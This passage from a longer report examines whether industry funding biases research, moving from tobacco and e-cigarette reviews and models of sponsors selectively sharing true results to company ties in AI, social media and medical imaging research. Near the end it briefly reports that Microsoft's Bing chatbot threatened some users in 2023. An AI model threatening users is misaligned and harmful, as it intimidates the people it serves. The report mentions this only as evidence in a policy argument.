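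Their ratio of 1.34 is much smaller than the sevenfold difference among the tobacco reviews. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a drug trial has to report some numbers and a reviewer has more freedom. But they suggest that the tobacco result is an extreme case and that the funding effect in another industry is likely to be smaller.

### The same test on e-cigarettes

Charlotta Pisinger and two colleagues applied a similar method to laboratory studies of e-cigarettes. *E-cig industry-funded research is less likely to find harms* (Glantz, 2019) reprints their summary. They took 94 studies that had analysed the liquid or vapour, or tested it on cells, and had two assessors read the abstracts without knowing who wrote them. Of the studies whose authors had no financial conflict of interest, 95.1 per cent found potentially harmful effects or substances, compared with 39.4 per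 cent of those with any conflict and 7.7 per cent of those connected with the tobacco industry. The odds of finding no harm were about 67 times as high with an industry-related conflict as with none, with an interval from 8 to 553.

Gannon, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, call this a meta-analysis, but Pisinger's team counted conclusions and did not pool any measurements of toxicity. Some of the percentages also come from small groups of studies. The percentages are consistent with 58 of 61 studies without a conflict of interest, 13 of 33 with one, and 1 of 13 with tobacco industry ties.

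Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation. A study could count as finding potential harm if it detects any amount of a harmful substance in the vapour. Another study might compare the vapour with cigarette smoke and correctly report that it contains much less of the same substance. If company scientists mostly compare vapour with smoke and university scientists mostly compare it with clean air, their abstracts will disagree even though their measurements agree. Companies would still benefit from the choice of comparison, and a count of abstracts cannot show whether the gap comes from that choice or from a slanted reading of the same results.

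A funding effect in one part of a subject need not carry over to another. The Cochrane review *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* examines whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. It included studies with tobacco or vaping industry funding, and its conclusions stayed the same when the analysis was repeated without them. This is a more direct way to test whether sponsored studies distort a body of evidence, although it works only when enough independent studies remain.

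### Whether the belief or the money came first

Barnes and Bero thought the industry might be trying to influence scientific opinion by "flooding the scientific literature" with reviews that supported its position. Their table fits that account, but it would look much the same if no author had changed his mind for money. A company that wants favourable reviews can look for scientists who already doubt that secondhand smoke is dangerous and pay them or invite them to a symposium, in which case their existing beliefs would explain their ties to the industry.

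The broad definition of affiliation makes this possibility more serious. If speaking at a company's meeting counted as affiliation, and the company invited people because it liked their views, then some of the association between affiliation and conclusions existed before the company paid anyone. It can be hard to tell which came first, as with Peter Lee, the statistician who published the Japanese spousal study for the industry. Law (1993), reviewing Lee's 1992 book *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality* under the same title, observed that Lee had been arguing for many years that there was no hazard, and complained that the book did not disclose his consultancy for the tobacco industry. Lee may have consulted for the companies because he agreed with them, or come to agree with them while he consulted, or both.

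In a second study in Glantz's post, Christina Martinez and colleagues examined 404 publications on e-cigarettes and found that those with declared conflicts were about twice as likely to favour e-cigarette use. Most of the conflicts were with pharmaceutical companies, some of which sell nicotine patches and other aids that compete with e-cigarettes. This is hard to explain if sponsors simply buy conclusions. Perhaps researchers who want to help smokers quit are drawn both to working with drug companies and to e-cigarettes, in which case the same motive explains both the ties and the conclusions.

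Separating the explanations would require comparing what the same authors wrote before and after they first took a company's money. Barnes and Bero compared different authors with each other, not the same authors over time. Whether the money or the opinion came first, though, mattered less for readers in the 1990s than it does for judging the authors' honesty. The 31 affiliated reviews raised the share concluding that secondhand smoke was harmless from 13 to 37 per cent. If company money paid for reviews that nobody would otherwise have written, it made a minority opinion look like one side of an evenly divided dispute, even if every author was sincere.

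### Misleading people with true results

Philosophers of science have used simple computer models to study how this can happen when all the scientists are honest. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) model scientists choosing between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. The scientists know that the old treatment works half the time. The new one works 55 per cent of the time, but they don't know whether it works 55 or only 45 per cent of the time.

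Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. Those who think it is probably better try it on some patients. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to revise their confidence in light of their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. Scientists who prefer the old treatment keep using it, so they produce no new evidence about the new one. A run of the model ends when all the scientists are more than 99 per cent sure that the new treatment is better, or when all have rejected it.

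The model also has policymakers, who start out sceptical and run no trials of their own. They hear from some of the scientists and from a sponsor, which wants them to keep the old treatment. The sponsor can only choose which results to pass on, and cannot invent results or run a badly designed trial.

Weatherall and colleagues studied two ways a sponsor can choose which results to share. In "selective sharing", the sponsor passes on only the discouraging results from independent scientists, much as the tobacco companies did in 1954 with their booklet for doctors. In "biased production", the sponsor runs its own trials and releases only the discouraging ones, which is a kind of selective publication.

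### A worked example

Suppose ten studies each give the new treatment to ten patients. A success is more likely if the true success rate is 55 per cent than if it is 45 per cent, so each success multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 55/45, or about 1.22. Each failure divides the odds by the same number, so only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters.

On average, the 100 patients will produce 55 successes and 45 failures, a difference of ten, and 1.22 to the tenth power is about 7.4. Someone who starts out 25 per cent confident in the new treatment and sees every study will typically end up about 71 per cent confident.

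By chance, though, some of the studies will go the wrong way. A study of ten patients has a 26 per cent probability of four or fewer successes even though the true rate is 55 per cent. If the sponsor releases only these discouraging studies, people will see two or three of the ten. On average they will see about 26 patients, with 9 successes and 17 failures. The excess of failures, 7.9 to be more exact, multiplies the odds on the truth by about 0.2. The same person's confidence falls from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent. (These are typical figures, worked out from the expected change in the logarithm of the odds. Any one set of ten studies could come out higher or lower.)

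Every result in the example is real, and the person has applied Bayes' rule correctly to each of them. Her mistake is to treat the selected studies as if they were all the studies. If she knew that the sponsor had run ten and was releasing only the discouraging ones, she could also learn from the seven or eight it kept back, since each of those must have had at least five successes. Counting them properly would multiply the odds on the truth by about 3.9, instead of reducing those odds to a fifth. She could do this without seeing any unpublished figures, as long as she knew how many studies the sponsor had run and how it decided which to release. In the 1980s, nobody outside Philip Morris knew enough to make this correction for its secret Cologne experiments.

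Policymakers usually hear from independent scientists too. Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war, in which the scientists' reports raise the odds on average and the sponsor's selection lowers them. Suppose that independent scientists ran the ten studies in the example and the sponsor forwards the discouraging ones. Each study that a policymaker hears about directly multiplies the odds by 1.22 on average. She would have to hear about eight of the ten directly to cancel out the sponsor's selection. If she hears about five, she will usually move away from the truth.

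### Why small studies help the sponsor

The size of each study matters a great deal. Suppose the sponsor can afford 100 patients in total and releases a study only if fewer than half the patients in it did well.

| How the sponsor divides 100 patients | Chance that a given study is discouraging | Typical effect on the odds of releasing only those |
|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of 1 patient | 45% | multiplied by 0.0001 |
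| 20 studies of 5 | 41% | multiplied by 0.06 |
| 10 studies of 10 | 26% | multiplied by 0.2 |
| 1 study of 100 | 13% | multiplied by 0.85 |

A sponsor that runs a single large study has nothing it wants to release 87 per cent of the time, but if it runs 100 studies of one patient each, it can publish about 45 failures and no successes. No journal would accept a study of one patient, but in simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, smaller studies also served the sponsor better at more realistic sizes. They concluded that a sponsor should make its studies as small as it can get away with.

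Independent scientists can also supply the sponsor with small studies by accident. In the simulations, policymakers were worse informed when 100 patients were split evenly among ten scientists than when they were split evenly between two. Without a sponsor, the split made little difference. The paper therefore recommends that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing. Universities could also help by giving more credit for a strong study that finds nothing than for several weak ones with surprising results.

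In the model, adding more scientists does not always help. If each policymaker can listen to only a few, the extra scientists mainly give a sponsor that shares other people's work more discouraging results to choose from. A long scientific debate can also hurt. Earlier work with similar models suggested that communities in which scientists communicate less are more likely to find the truth, because they do not settle on an answer too early. But when the sponsor influences policymakers more than the scientists do, every additional round of debate gives it more results to share. Limiting communication may then help scientists find the truth but leave the public more misled.

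A journalist with no motive to mislead can have the same effect, but weaker. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the sponsor in their model with a reporter who shared one result for each side in every round, as a federal rule expected US broadcasters to do from 1949 to 1987. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because results favouring the better treatment were stronger on average, but they took much longer than when the reporter shared every result or two chosen at random.

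### From the model to the reviews

The model is relevant to Barnes and Bero's findings because reviewers choose which results their readers see. Bero reports that about 20 per cent of peer-reviewed articles on secondhand smoke had statistically non-significant results. A reviewer could have cited mostly these articles without making any false statements.

The tobacco industry argued that independent reviews were biased in the opposite direction, because journals preferred significant results and reviewers therefore never saw many of the studies that had found nothing. Bero calls this argument invalid because non-significant studies were published, though they took about two years longer to appear. Her evidence refutes the claim that no such studies were published, but it is weaker against the claim that many were not, because a count of published articles doesn't show how many studies went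 unpublished. The better answer is for reviewers to search for unpublished studies and explain how they searched, as Cochrane reviewers try to do.

*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* examines recent work funded by the foundation, which Philip Morris International financed. Several of the foundation's literature reviews relied on tobacco-funded studies without disclosing that funding, and did not explain how the reviewers chose their sources. One systematic review did not list the studies it included. These omissions do not prove that the reviewers chose studies selectively, but they prevent readers from checking.

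The model's assumptions limit how much history it can explain. Its policymakers take every result at face value and never grow suspicious of a source that reports only results pointing one way. It allows only two possible success rates, and all trials measure the same thing in the same way, whereas real disputes about tobacco were often about methods. Policymakers may also count a result twice, once from the scientist and once from the sponsor. When Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without the double counting, the sponsor's effect shrank but did not disappear. They also excluded the runs in which the scientists reached the wrong answer, at most about a tenth of the total.

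Weatherall and colleagues believe the model strengthens the historical case that the companies' strategy delayed action on smoking. The model shows that the strategy could have worked without fraud, but not how much of the delay was due to the strategy and how much to the popularity of smoking or the companies' political donations, which the researchers mention as rival explanations. The model may fit secondhand smoke better than smoking itself. In the simulations, the sponsor fails when the difference between the options is large, because few studies then favor the wrong option. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, but secondhand smoke has a much smaller effect, so misleading results are much more likely.

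### Industrial selection

A sponsor can also influence research before there are results to choose from. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can do this by funding scientists who already use methods that suit the company, a process the paper calls industrial selection. The main example is a group of heart drugs.

Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, so in the 1970s many cardiologists expected that drugs to suppress arrhythmias would save lives. They disagreed about how to test the idea. Bernard Lown, a professor at Harvard, warned in 1979 that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and measured how many died. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the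 drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks, while measuring survival took years and cost far more.

The drug companies mostly funded the quicker method. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference they organised on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Company-funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and suppression of arrhythmias gradually became the usual measure of success, even for researchers without company funding.

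In 1989 a large randomised trial finally compared death rates. Patients who took the drugs were much more likely to die than those who did not. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner emphasise that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began to work with industry. Many company-funded researchers also played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger. So although the tobacco reviews leave open whether researchers' views or their funding came first, there is some evidence in this case that the views did.

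Their account of Winkle complicates this a little. He originally had industry funding, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began much more rigorous studies. That is selection, since nobody pressed him to change his findings. But other researchers could have seen what happened to him. We can't infer from Morganroth's unchanged views whether they would have changed, as Winkle's did, if he had less to lose. Selection and temptation can operate together, and the published record would look much the same.

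### Selection without corruption

To show that selection alone is enough, Holman and Bruner built a model in which money doesn't affect anyone's judgement. It resembles the model of the two treatments, but here the better option is to give no drug, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the drug. Each of 20 researchers measures success slightly differently, so the drug looks better than it is to some and worse to others. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method overstates the drug's success by more than a set amount.

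The extra trials have an immediate effect, because colleagues see more results from the funded researchers. They also have a slower effect on which methods newcomers learn. From time to time a newcomer replaces a researcher who leaves, and copies the method of an existing one. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely newcomers are to copy that researcher. Suppose that all 20 researchers run 75 trials a round, and the company pays for another 100 by each of the four whose methods it likes. Those four are a fifth of the community but now run 37 per cent of the trials, so more than a third of newcomers will learn their methods. Over time, the methods that favour the company spread, although no one has changed method for money.

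In the simulations, even modest funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made it less likely still. Choosing which researchers to fund had no effect when they all measured success in the same way, because the company had no reason to prefer any of them. Even without company funding, more communities reached the wrong answer as methods became more diverse.

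Public money did not automatically correct the bias. Holman and Bruner added an independent agency to their simulations that gave grants to anyone who ran at least 75 trials a round. A researcher who could manage 60 trials alone but ran 80 with company support would qualify, while a colleague who managed 70 without help would not. The agency therefore reinforced the company's choice of researchers, and it made the community less accurate. When the agency ignored company-funded trials, its grants helped considerably. Holman and Bruner concede that scientists might object to a rule that disregards some of their work.

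Holman and Bruner assume in their model that a company can tell in advance which methods will favour it, and that newcomers copy productive researchers without checking whether their methods are good. The first assumption seems reasonable for the heart drugs, where everyone knew which test was quicker and easier to pass. The second makes scientific training look worse than most of it is, and scientists do sometimes run the decisive trial, as cardiologists did in 1989. Holman and Bruner also made the researchers in the model honest, so the simulations can show that bias does not require corruption, but they cannot rule out corruption in any particular case.

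A company can choose which topics to fund as well as which methods. Weatherall and colleagues mention that the Tobacco Industry Research Committee supported asbestos research by Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute. Hueper showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies could use his work to draw attention away from smoking. Reviewers who score each study for quality would have no reason to give such work a lower score.

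Industrial selection also makes the funding effect harder to measure. Barnes and Bero compared authors with and without industry ties, and advised readers to consider authors' affiliations. But by the mid-1980s, some cardiologists who took no company money were also judging heart drugs by whether they suppressed arrhythmias. They had nothing to disclose, and a comparison of funded and unfunded papers would have shown the two groups in agreement. As a sponsor's preferred method spreads through a field, the measurable difference between funded and unfunded papers shrinks. Sorting AI papers by their authors' company ties would run into the same problem.

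## The Grey Hoodie Project and later counts of company ties in AI research

For each review of secondhand smoke, Barnes and Bero recorded whether its authors had ties to tobacco companies and what it concluded. Researchers who study AI have counted company ties in tens of thousands of papers, but they have hardly ever recorded what the papers concluded. The counts show how common the ties are, but almost nobody has tested whether company-funded AI papers are more likely to reach conclusions that favour companies.

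### Four reasons to fund a university

Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School made the first sustained comparison of tobacco and technology funding in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). The title is based on Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists who would speak against smoking restrictions, and the grey hoodie stands for computer scientists.

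"The Grey Hoodie Project" uses the literature on tobacco to identify four goals that companies pursue when they fund universities: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to influence the questions that individual scientists ask, and to find sympathetic academics who may be useful later. It then looks for signs of each goal in the behaviour of 14 technology companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

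For the first goal, "The Grey Hoodie Project" compares the tobacco companies' Frank Statement with Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to Congress, in which he admitted that Facebook had not done enough to prevent abuse and promised to let independent academics study elections. It also notes that Google has publicised how many papers on responsible AI its researchers have released, citing more than 75 in a 2019 statement and more than 200 in a 2020 one. The tobacco companies used the Council for Tobacco Research's totals in much the same way.

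The evidence for influence over events is mostly about who sponsors and organises them. From 2015 to 2019, every ethics workshop at the NeurIPS conference except one had at least one organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of the 14 companies. The exception was a workshop on financial services that featured four heads of AI from big banks. The tobacco example is stronger, because Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Abdalla and Abdalla give no similar example of a technology company punishing a university. They mention Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry and has said little about its funders' ethical problems, but they concede that it may have other reasons for saying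 little.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" cites press reports that Google told its own researchers to "strike a positive tone", and a count of professors' funding, as evidence that companies influence the questions scientists ask. As an example of companies using sympathetic academics, it cites a letter to Congress in which Google's Eric Schmidt relied on a Google-funded paper without mentioning the funding. A former employee of Google's policy department said he had deliberately used a professor to influence policy. Google says that its collaborations with universities "are not driven by policy influence in any way".

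Abdalla and Abdalla could rely on internal tobacco memos that courts had forced companies to disclose, but for technology they had news reports, a few leaked messages, lists of sponsors and professors' websites. They therefore say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academia, and argue that money can distort research without anyone intending it. Google reasoned similarly when the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, criticised its payments to academics. It replied that its rival Oracle funded the group.

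The comparison also gets part of the tobacco history wrong. Abdalla and Abdalla write that the people who decided on the Council for Tobacco Research's funding were usually lawyers, who refused any proposal that accepted that smoking was dangerous. Lawyers did choose the special projects, but the scientific board rated the ordinary applications, which received far more of the money. This correction arguably helps the comparison, since Abdalla and Abdalla worry most about a company that pays honest scientists and leaves them alone.

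### Money at four universities

The Grey Hoodie Project measured company funding using the websites and published CVs of tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Professors counted as company-funded if they had ever won a grant or award from any of the 14 companies. The wider category of "financial association" also included professors who had ever worked for one of the companies, even as an intern or consultant, and those who had graduate studies that one of the companies helped pay for. Professors counted as writing on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

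| Professors | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Share of all if no unknowns have a tie | Share of all if every unknown has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company grant or award: all computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| Company grant or award: AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% | 74% |
| Company grant or award: AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% | 71% |
| Any association: all computer science | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% | 91% |
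| Any association: AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% | 93% |
| Any association: AI ethics | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% | 98% |

The 52 per cent in the first row is 77 out of 149 professors, and it leaves out another 118 whose websites gave too little information. The share of all 267 would be 29 per cent if none of the 118 ever received company money, and 73 per cent if all of them did. Professors who publish a full list of awards may differ from those who do not, so the true share could be anywhere in that range.

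Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI professors as a comparison group, because companies might fund AI researchers whatever they write about. Professors who wrote on AI ethics were no more likely to have company grants than AI professors in general; the share was 58 per cent in both groups. The figures are therefore good evidence that companies fund a lot of AI research at these universities, but not that companies single out people who write about ethics. Some financial association was found for 32 of the 33 ethics authors and 75 of the 85 AI professors, but with so few people, that difference could be chance. This broader measure also counts a summer internship twenty years ago the same as a current grant.

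"The Grey Hoodie Project" states that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", which goes further than its data. The figure includes professors who received awards at any time in their careers, so it does not show whether they took the money before or after writing about ethics. The study also covered commentary on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* since 2015. Of 17 pieces, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial link to one of the companies. The study did not sort the professors' papers or the commentaries by their conclusions.

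### Objections to the comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge several limits to their work. The four universities are elite, and company money is probably more common there than elsewhere. Most people think that technology companies, unlike cigarette companies, have done more good than harm, and it is much easier to show that smoking killed someone than that a recommendation algorithm damaged a democracy. Researchers often need a company's permission to study its systems, so some accept a conflict of interest in order to do critical work.

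"The Grey Hoodie Project" also admits that tobacco was chosen partly for its emotional force, though a reader's disgust at tobacco companies is not evidence about Google. Early readers of the paper had insisted that peer review would protect computer science from its funders, and thought harder about the problem once tobacco came up. The comparison is fair on peer review, because a journal sent Lee's paper on Japanese wives to a referee who worked for the German cigarette manufacturers' association.

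Mohamed Abdalla declared a past internship at Google and partial funding from the Vector Institute. By his own definition he has a financial association with a large technology company, yet he still wrote the paper, so the category is a poor guide to what any one person will conclude.

Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, took a more favourable view of companies. They searched the text of 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Papers by company authors were cited more than papers by university authors, and took up some fashionable topics about two years earlier. Company authors also used words such as "privacy", "fairness" and "accountability" about as often as university authors, or perhaps slightly more often, though the difference was only about three percentage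 points and barely significant. Hagendorff and Meding concluded that universities had no ethical "superiority" over companies.

That conclusion rests on a crude measure. Hagendorff and Meding left the bibliographies in the papers they analyzed, so a paper could count as socially aware because of the title of something it cited. Their method also could show only whether authors mentioned a social question, not how they answered it, so a paper that found a company's product unfair would count the same as one that found it fair.

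They found more to criticise in disclosure. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the papers written only by university authors thanked a company in the acknowledgements, but only three papers in the whole collection had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. NeurIPS began requiring authors to disclose financial conflicts in 2020.

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of how much language-processing research relies on what companies produce, cites evidence that company-funded academics publish more than their colleagues and can take up more novel questions. It also cites the philosopher Bennett Holman, who helped build the model of industrial selection, as observing that policy researchers tend to favour ties between companies and universities while philosophers of science tend to condemn them. Both groups could be right, because funding can increase the amount of good research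 and still leave some questions neglected.

### Who pays for conference papers

Estimates of the industry's presence in AI research depend heavily on what researchers count as a company tie. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at where authors worked. They found at least one company author on 28 per cent of 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 per cent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Fewer than 3 per cent of the papers had only company authors, so most of those with a company author were collaborations with researchers outside industry.

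Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the funders acknowledged in AI papers. Their main analysis covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Companies had funded about 10 per cent of them, public and non-profit bodies had funded 51 per cent, and the rest named no funder. The company-funded share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. In language processing it averaged 11 per cent over the five years, about a third of the share found by counting affiliations. Employees rarely thank their employer for a salary, so a paper from a company's own laboratory can easily be counted as unfunded. NeurIPS is also missing because the database did not match it.

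Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for publicly funded papers and 10 for those with no named funder. One reason is that companies release widely used tools that researchers cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 per cent of publicly funded ones, but this comparison is misleading and the medians are better evidence. They used the h-index, the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, which was 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones. They then seem to have divided each figure by the number of papers in its group, which would mean that a publicly funded paper needed at least 893 citations to count as high-impact, while a company-funded paper needed only 570.

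The paper's full title also attributes "greater insularity" to company-funded work, meaning that its authors mostly cite each other. Gnewuch and colleagues measured this by taking the share of citations in company-funded papers that went to other company-funded papers, then subtracting the average share across all three groups (company-funded, publicly funded and no named funder). For example, if the share is 12 per cent for company-funded papers and 9 per cent for each of the other groups, the average is 10 per cent and the score is 2 percentage points, which is also the score they found in the real data. But the other two groups favoured their own kind even more by the same measure, so authors of every sort seem to cite work like their own.

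Gnewuch and colleagues did not record whether a paper's results suited the company that funded it, and Bosten and Kleinberg deferred the question of whether company authors present their findings differently. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, came somewhat closer to these questions by recording what researchers did with their funding. They studied 104,226 scientific papers that cite foundation models, the large AI models that others adapt to their own purposes. Some authors had received cloud credits from a company, which gave them free computing or model access. They were less likely to use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

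The choice of model is part of a study's design and affects whether anyone can check the result. If a company controls the only copy of a model, other scientists may be unable to rerun the study later. Trišović and Sivaloganathan call the link an association, since researchers who already wanted a closed model had more reason to apply for credits. They did not examine conclusions, but they used a language model to sort sentences from all those papers by how the researchers had used each AI model, and it agreed fairly well with human coders. Someone could probably sort conclusions the same way, so the labour involved is no longer much of a reason to leave them out.

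### Undeclared ties in social media research

Disclosure is easier to assess in social media research, because the leading journals have rules about it. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals. They searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which all own social media platforms. One of the team, Cailin O'Connor, had also worked on the model of how a sponsor can mislead policymakers with true results.

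They counted what they call disclosable ties, meaning funding, employment or collaboration recent enough to fall under a journal's disclosure rules, which cover the past three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. At least one author had such a tie on 49 per cent of the papers, but a reader could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had a disclosable tie.

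Some of these authors may have understood the rules differently, but that probably isn't the main reason ties went undeclared. The most common tie was collaboration, and a scientist might not consider an earlier paper written with a Microsoft employee a competing interest. If that explained most of the omissions, authors would have left out collaborations more often than grants or jobs, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar mix among declared and undeclared ties. The true share is probably higher than 49 per cent, because public records can miss ties. When the team also checked journal editors' CVs, they found that the public records had shown only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

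Only 21 per cent of the authors had a disclosable tie, but a paper counts if just one of its authors has one. If every paper had four authors and ties were spread at random, about 60 per cent of papers would count. Company-years, which count each year that each company funded or worked with an author, give better evidence that companies concentrate on a few people. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of all company-years, and one author had 33. If everyone with a tie had the same number, the top tenth would account for about half at most. Authors with six or more papers in the collection almost always had a tie, but this doesn't show whether companies seek out successful scientists or help to make them successful.

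Scientists with company ties often judge other people's work too. Of the 80 academics who edited these papers, 34 per cent had a tie to one of the companies. Editors with disclosable ties handled 35 per cent of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers mentioned those ties. About 30 per cent of the 82 reviewers whom the journals named had recent ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that some 80 per cent of the papers had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones. Reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical, though, and the estimate counts a paper by independent authors if one of its reviewers once had a company grant.

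The team also compared company ties across topics, which they identified by grouping papers that cite the same sources. Ties were more common than the average for the whole collection in research on how people share misinformation, much of which used experiments with false headlines. They were less common than average in research on platform dynamics, and about average in the other three topics: mental health, social networks and political behaviour.

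Distraction research would produce this pattern, since it draws attention to users' mistakes instead of the product's design. The pattern could also arise if companies funded misinformation research because politicians and the public demanded it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether company ties changed scientists' priorities or companies chose scientists whose priorities already suited them.

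They left the study of bias in "framings and findings" to future work, so they did not test for a funding effect. An outsider would find it hard to run that test, because they have not released their data, to protect the people involved. They did publish a detailed list of their own ties, including a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 that named Jevin West among its senior staff, although he received no money from it.

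### The search for a funding effect

Medicine is a good place to look for a link between funding and results, because doctors can mark a diagnostic program's answers right or wrong. In *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, Husarek, Hess and colleagues (2024) pooled 17 studies of programs that look for broken bones in X-rays and grouped the results by who had paid for the study. Fifteen of the studies tested a program working alone. The lower half of the table applies the averages from those fifteen to 1,000 hypothetical patients, 300 of them with a fracture.

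| | Company-funded studies (4) | Other studies (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of fractures found) | 94% | 89% |
| Specificity (share of patients without fractures correctly cleared) | 86% | 90% |
| Patients with missed fractures, out of 300 | 18 | 33 |
| False alarms, out of 700 | 98 | 70 |
| Total errors, out of 1,000 | 116 | 103 |

In the company-funded studies, the programs missed fewer fractures (higher sensitivity) but raised more false alarms. Any program will do this if its makers set it to flag more doubtful cases, so the figures do not show that company-funded studies made the programs look better overall. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and Husarek and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain the differences. In their discussion, they nevertheless treat the higher sensitivity as a possible sign of selective reporting.

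The studies also differed in how they established who really had a fracture. In most, experts examined the same X-rays as the program, but two used CT scans or CT reports. CT can reveal fractures that are invisible on an X-ray, so it is a harder test, and the programs in those two studies found only 42 and 72 per cent of the fractures. Neither study had company funding, and all six company-funded studies relied on X-rays. If companies avoid the harder test, that is design bias, and it would account for part of the gap in sensitivity. But only two of the eleven other studies used CT, so it could easily be chance that none of the six funded studies did.

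Other medical reviews describe a pattern of company involvement without measuring it. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of programs that read brain scans, classes 86 per cent of its literature as independent. For one newer use of the programs, however, it reports that the most favourable claims often come from manufacturers' briefs or company-led pilot studies, while independent comparisons find that rival products perform about equally well. *Artificial intelligence in breast imaging*, a 2025 review in German, reports that software makers often buy their training images from clinics that do not explain how they labelled them, and that company employees regularly co-author the studies that later test the product.

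Nobody appears to have made this comparison for machine learning as a whole, or for research on whether AI makes workers more productive, even though AI companies have an obvious interest in the answer. The fracture studies are the closest, and they don't show a clear advantage for the sponsor. So nobody has demonstrated a funding effect in AI research like the one in reviews of secondhand smoke, but there is also no good evidence that AI research is free of one.

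It is hard to test whether company funding affects the conclusions of AI research, partly because most machine-learning papers propose a new method and report that it works. Almost all authors reach a favourable conclusion about their own method, whoever funded the work. A fair test needs enough independent papers that answer a question in which companies have a stake, such as whether a model discriminates or whether a platform harms its users.

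The number of papers needed depends on the size of the effect. If 94 per cent of company-funded papers and 13 per cent of the others reached the conclusion that suited the industry, as in the tobacco reviews, ten papers in each group would be enough to show the difference. The difference in drug trials is much smaller. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between 80 and 60 per cent, a researcher would need about 80 papers in each group. The 295 social media papers would be enough if they were all on the same question, but the largest of the five topics has only 82 papers in total.

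Even a clear difference would not show whether money changed anyone's mind. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing what the same authors published before and after they joined a company, a comparison that was missing for tobacco. They have made their data on language-processing papers public, so others could try it.

### How much evidence a law needs

Some AI researchers have extended the tobacco comparison to arguments about regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to the view that governments should wait for strong evidence of harm before they regulate AI. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also asked for more evidence, which delayed regulation until long after people needed it.

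Casper and colleagues claim that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on the causes. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure and neglect the rest. A good safety record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, since *Challenger* completed nine successful flights before it exploded. Companies also pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues argue that if governments act only on the evidence they have, they will overlook the risks that nobody has had the means or the motive to study.

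For company funding, they rely on the Grey Hoodie Project but overstate its findings. They write that the "large majority" of computer science academics have received money from or worked for large technology companies. In that paper, Abdalla and Abdalla found this for 84 per cent of the professors whose history they could trace at four elite universities, or 47 per cent of all the professors there.

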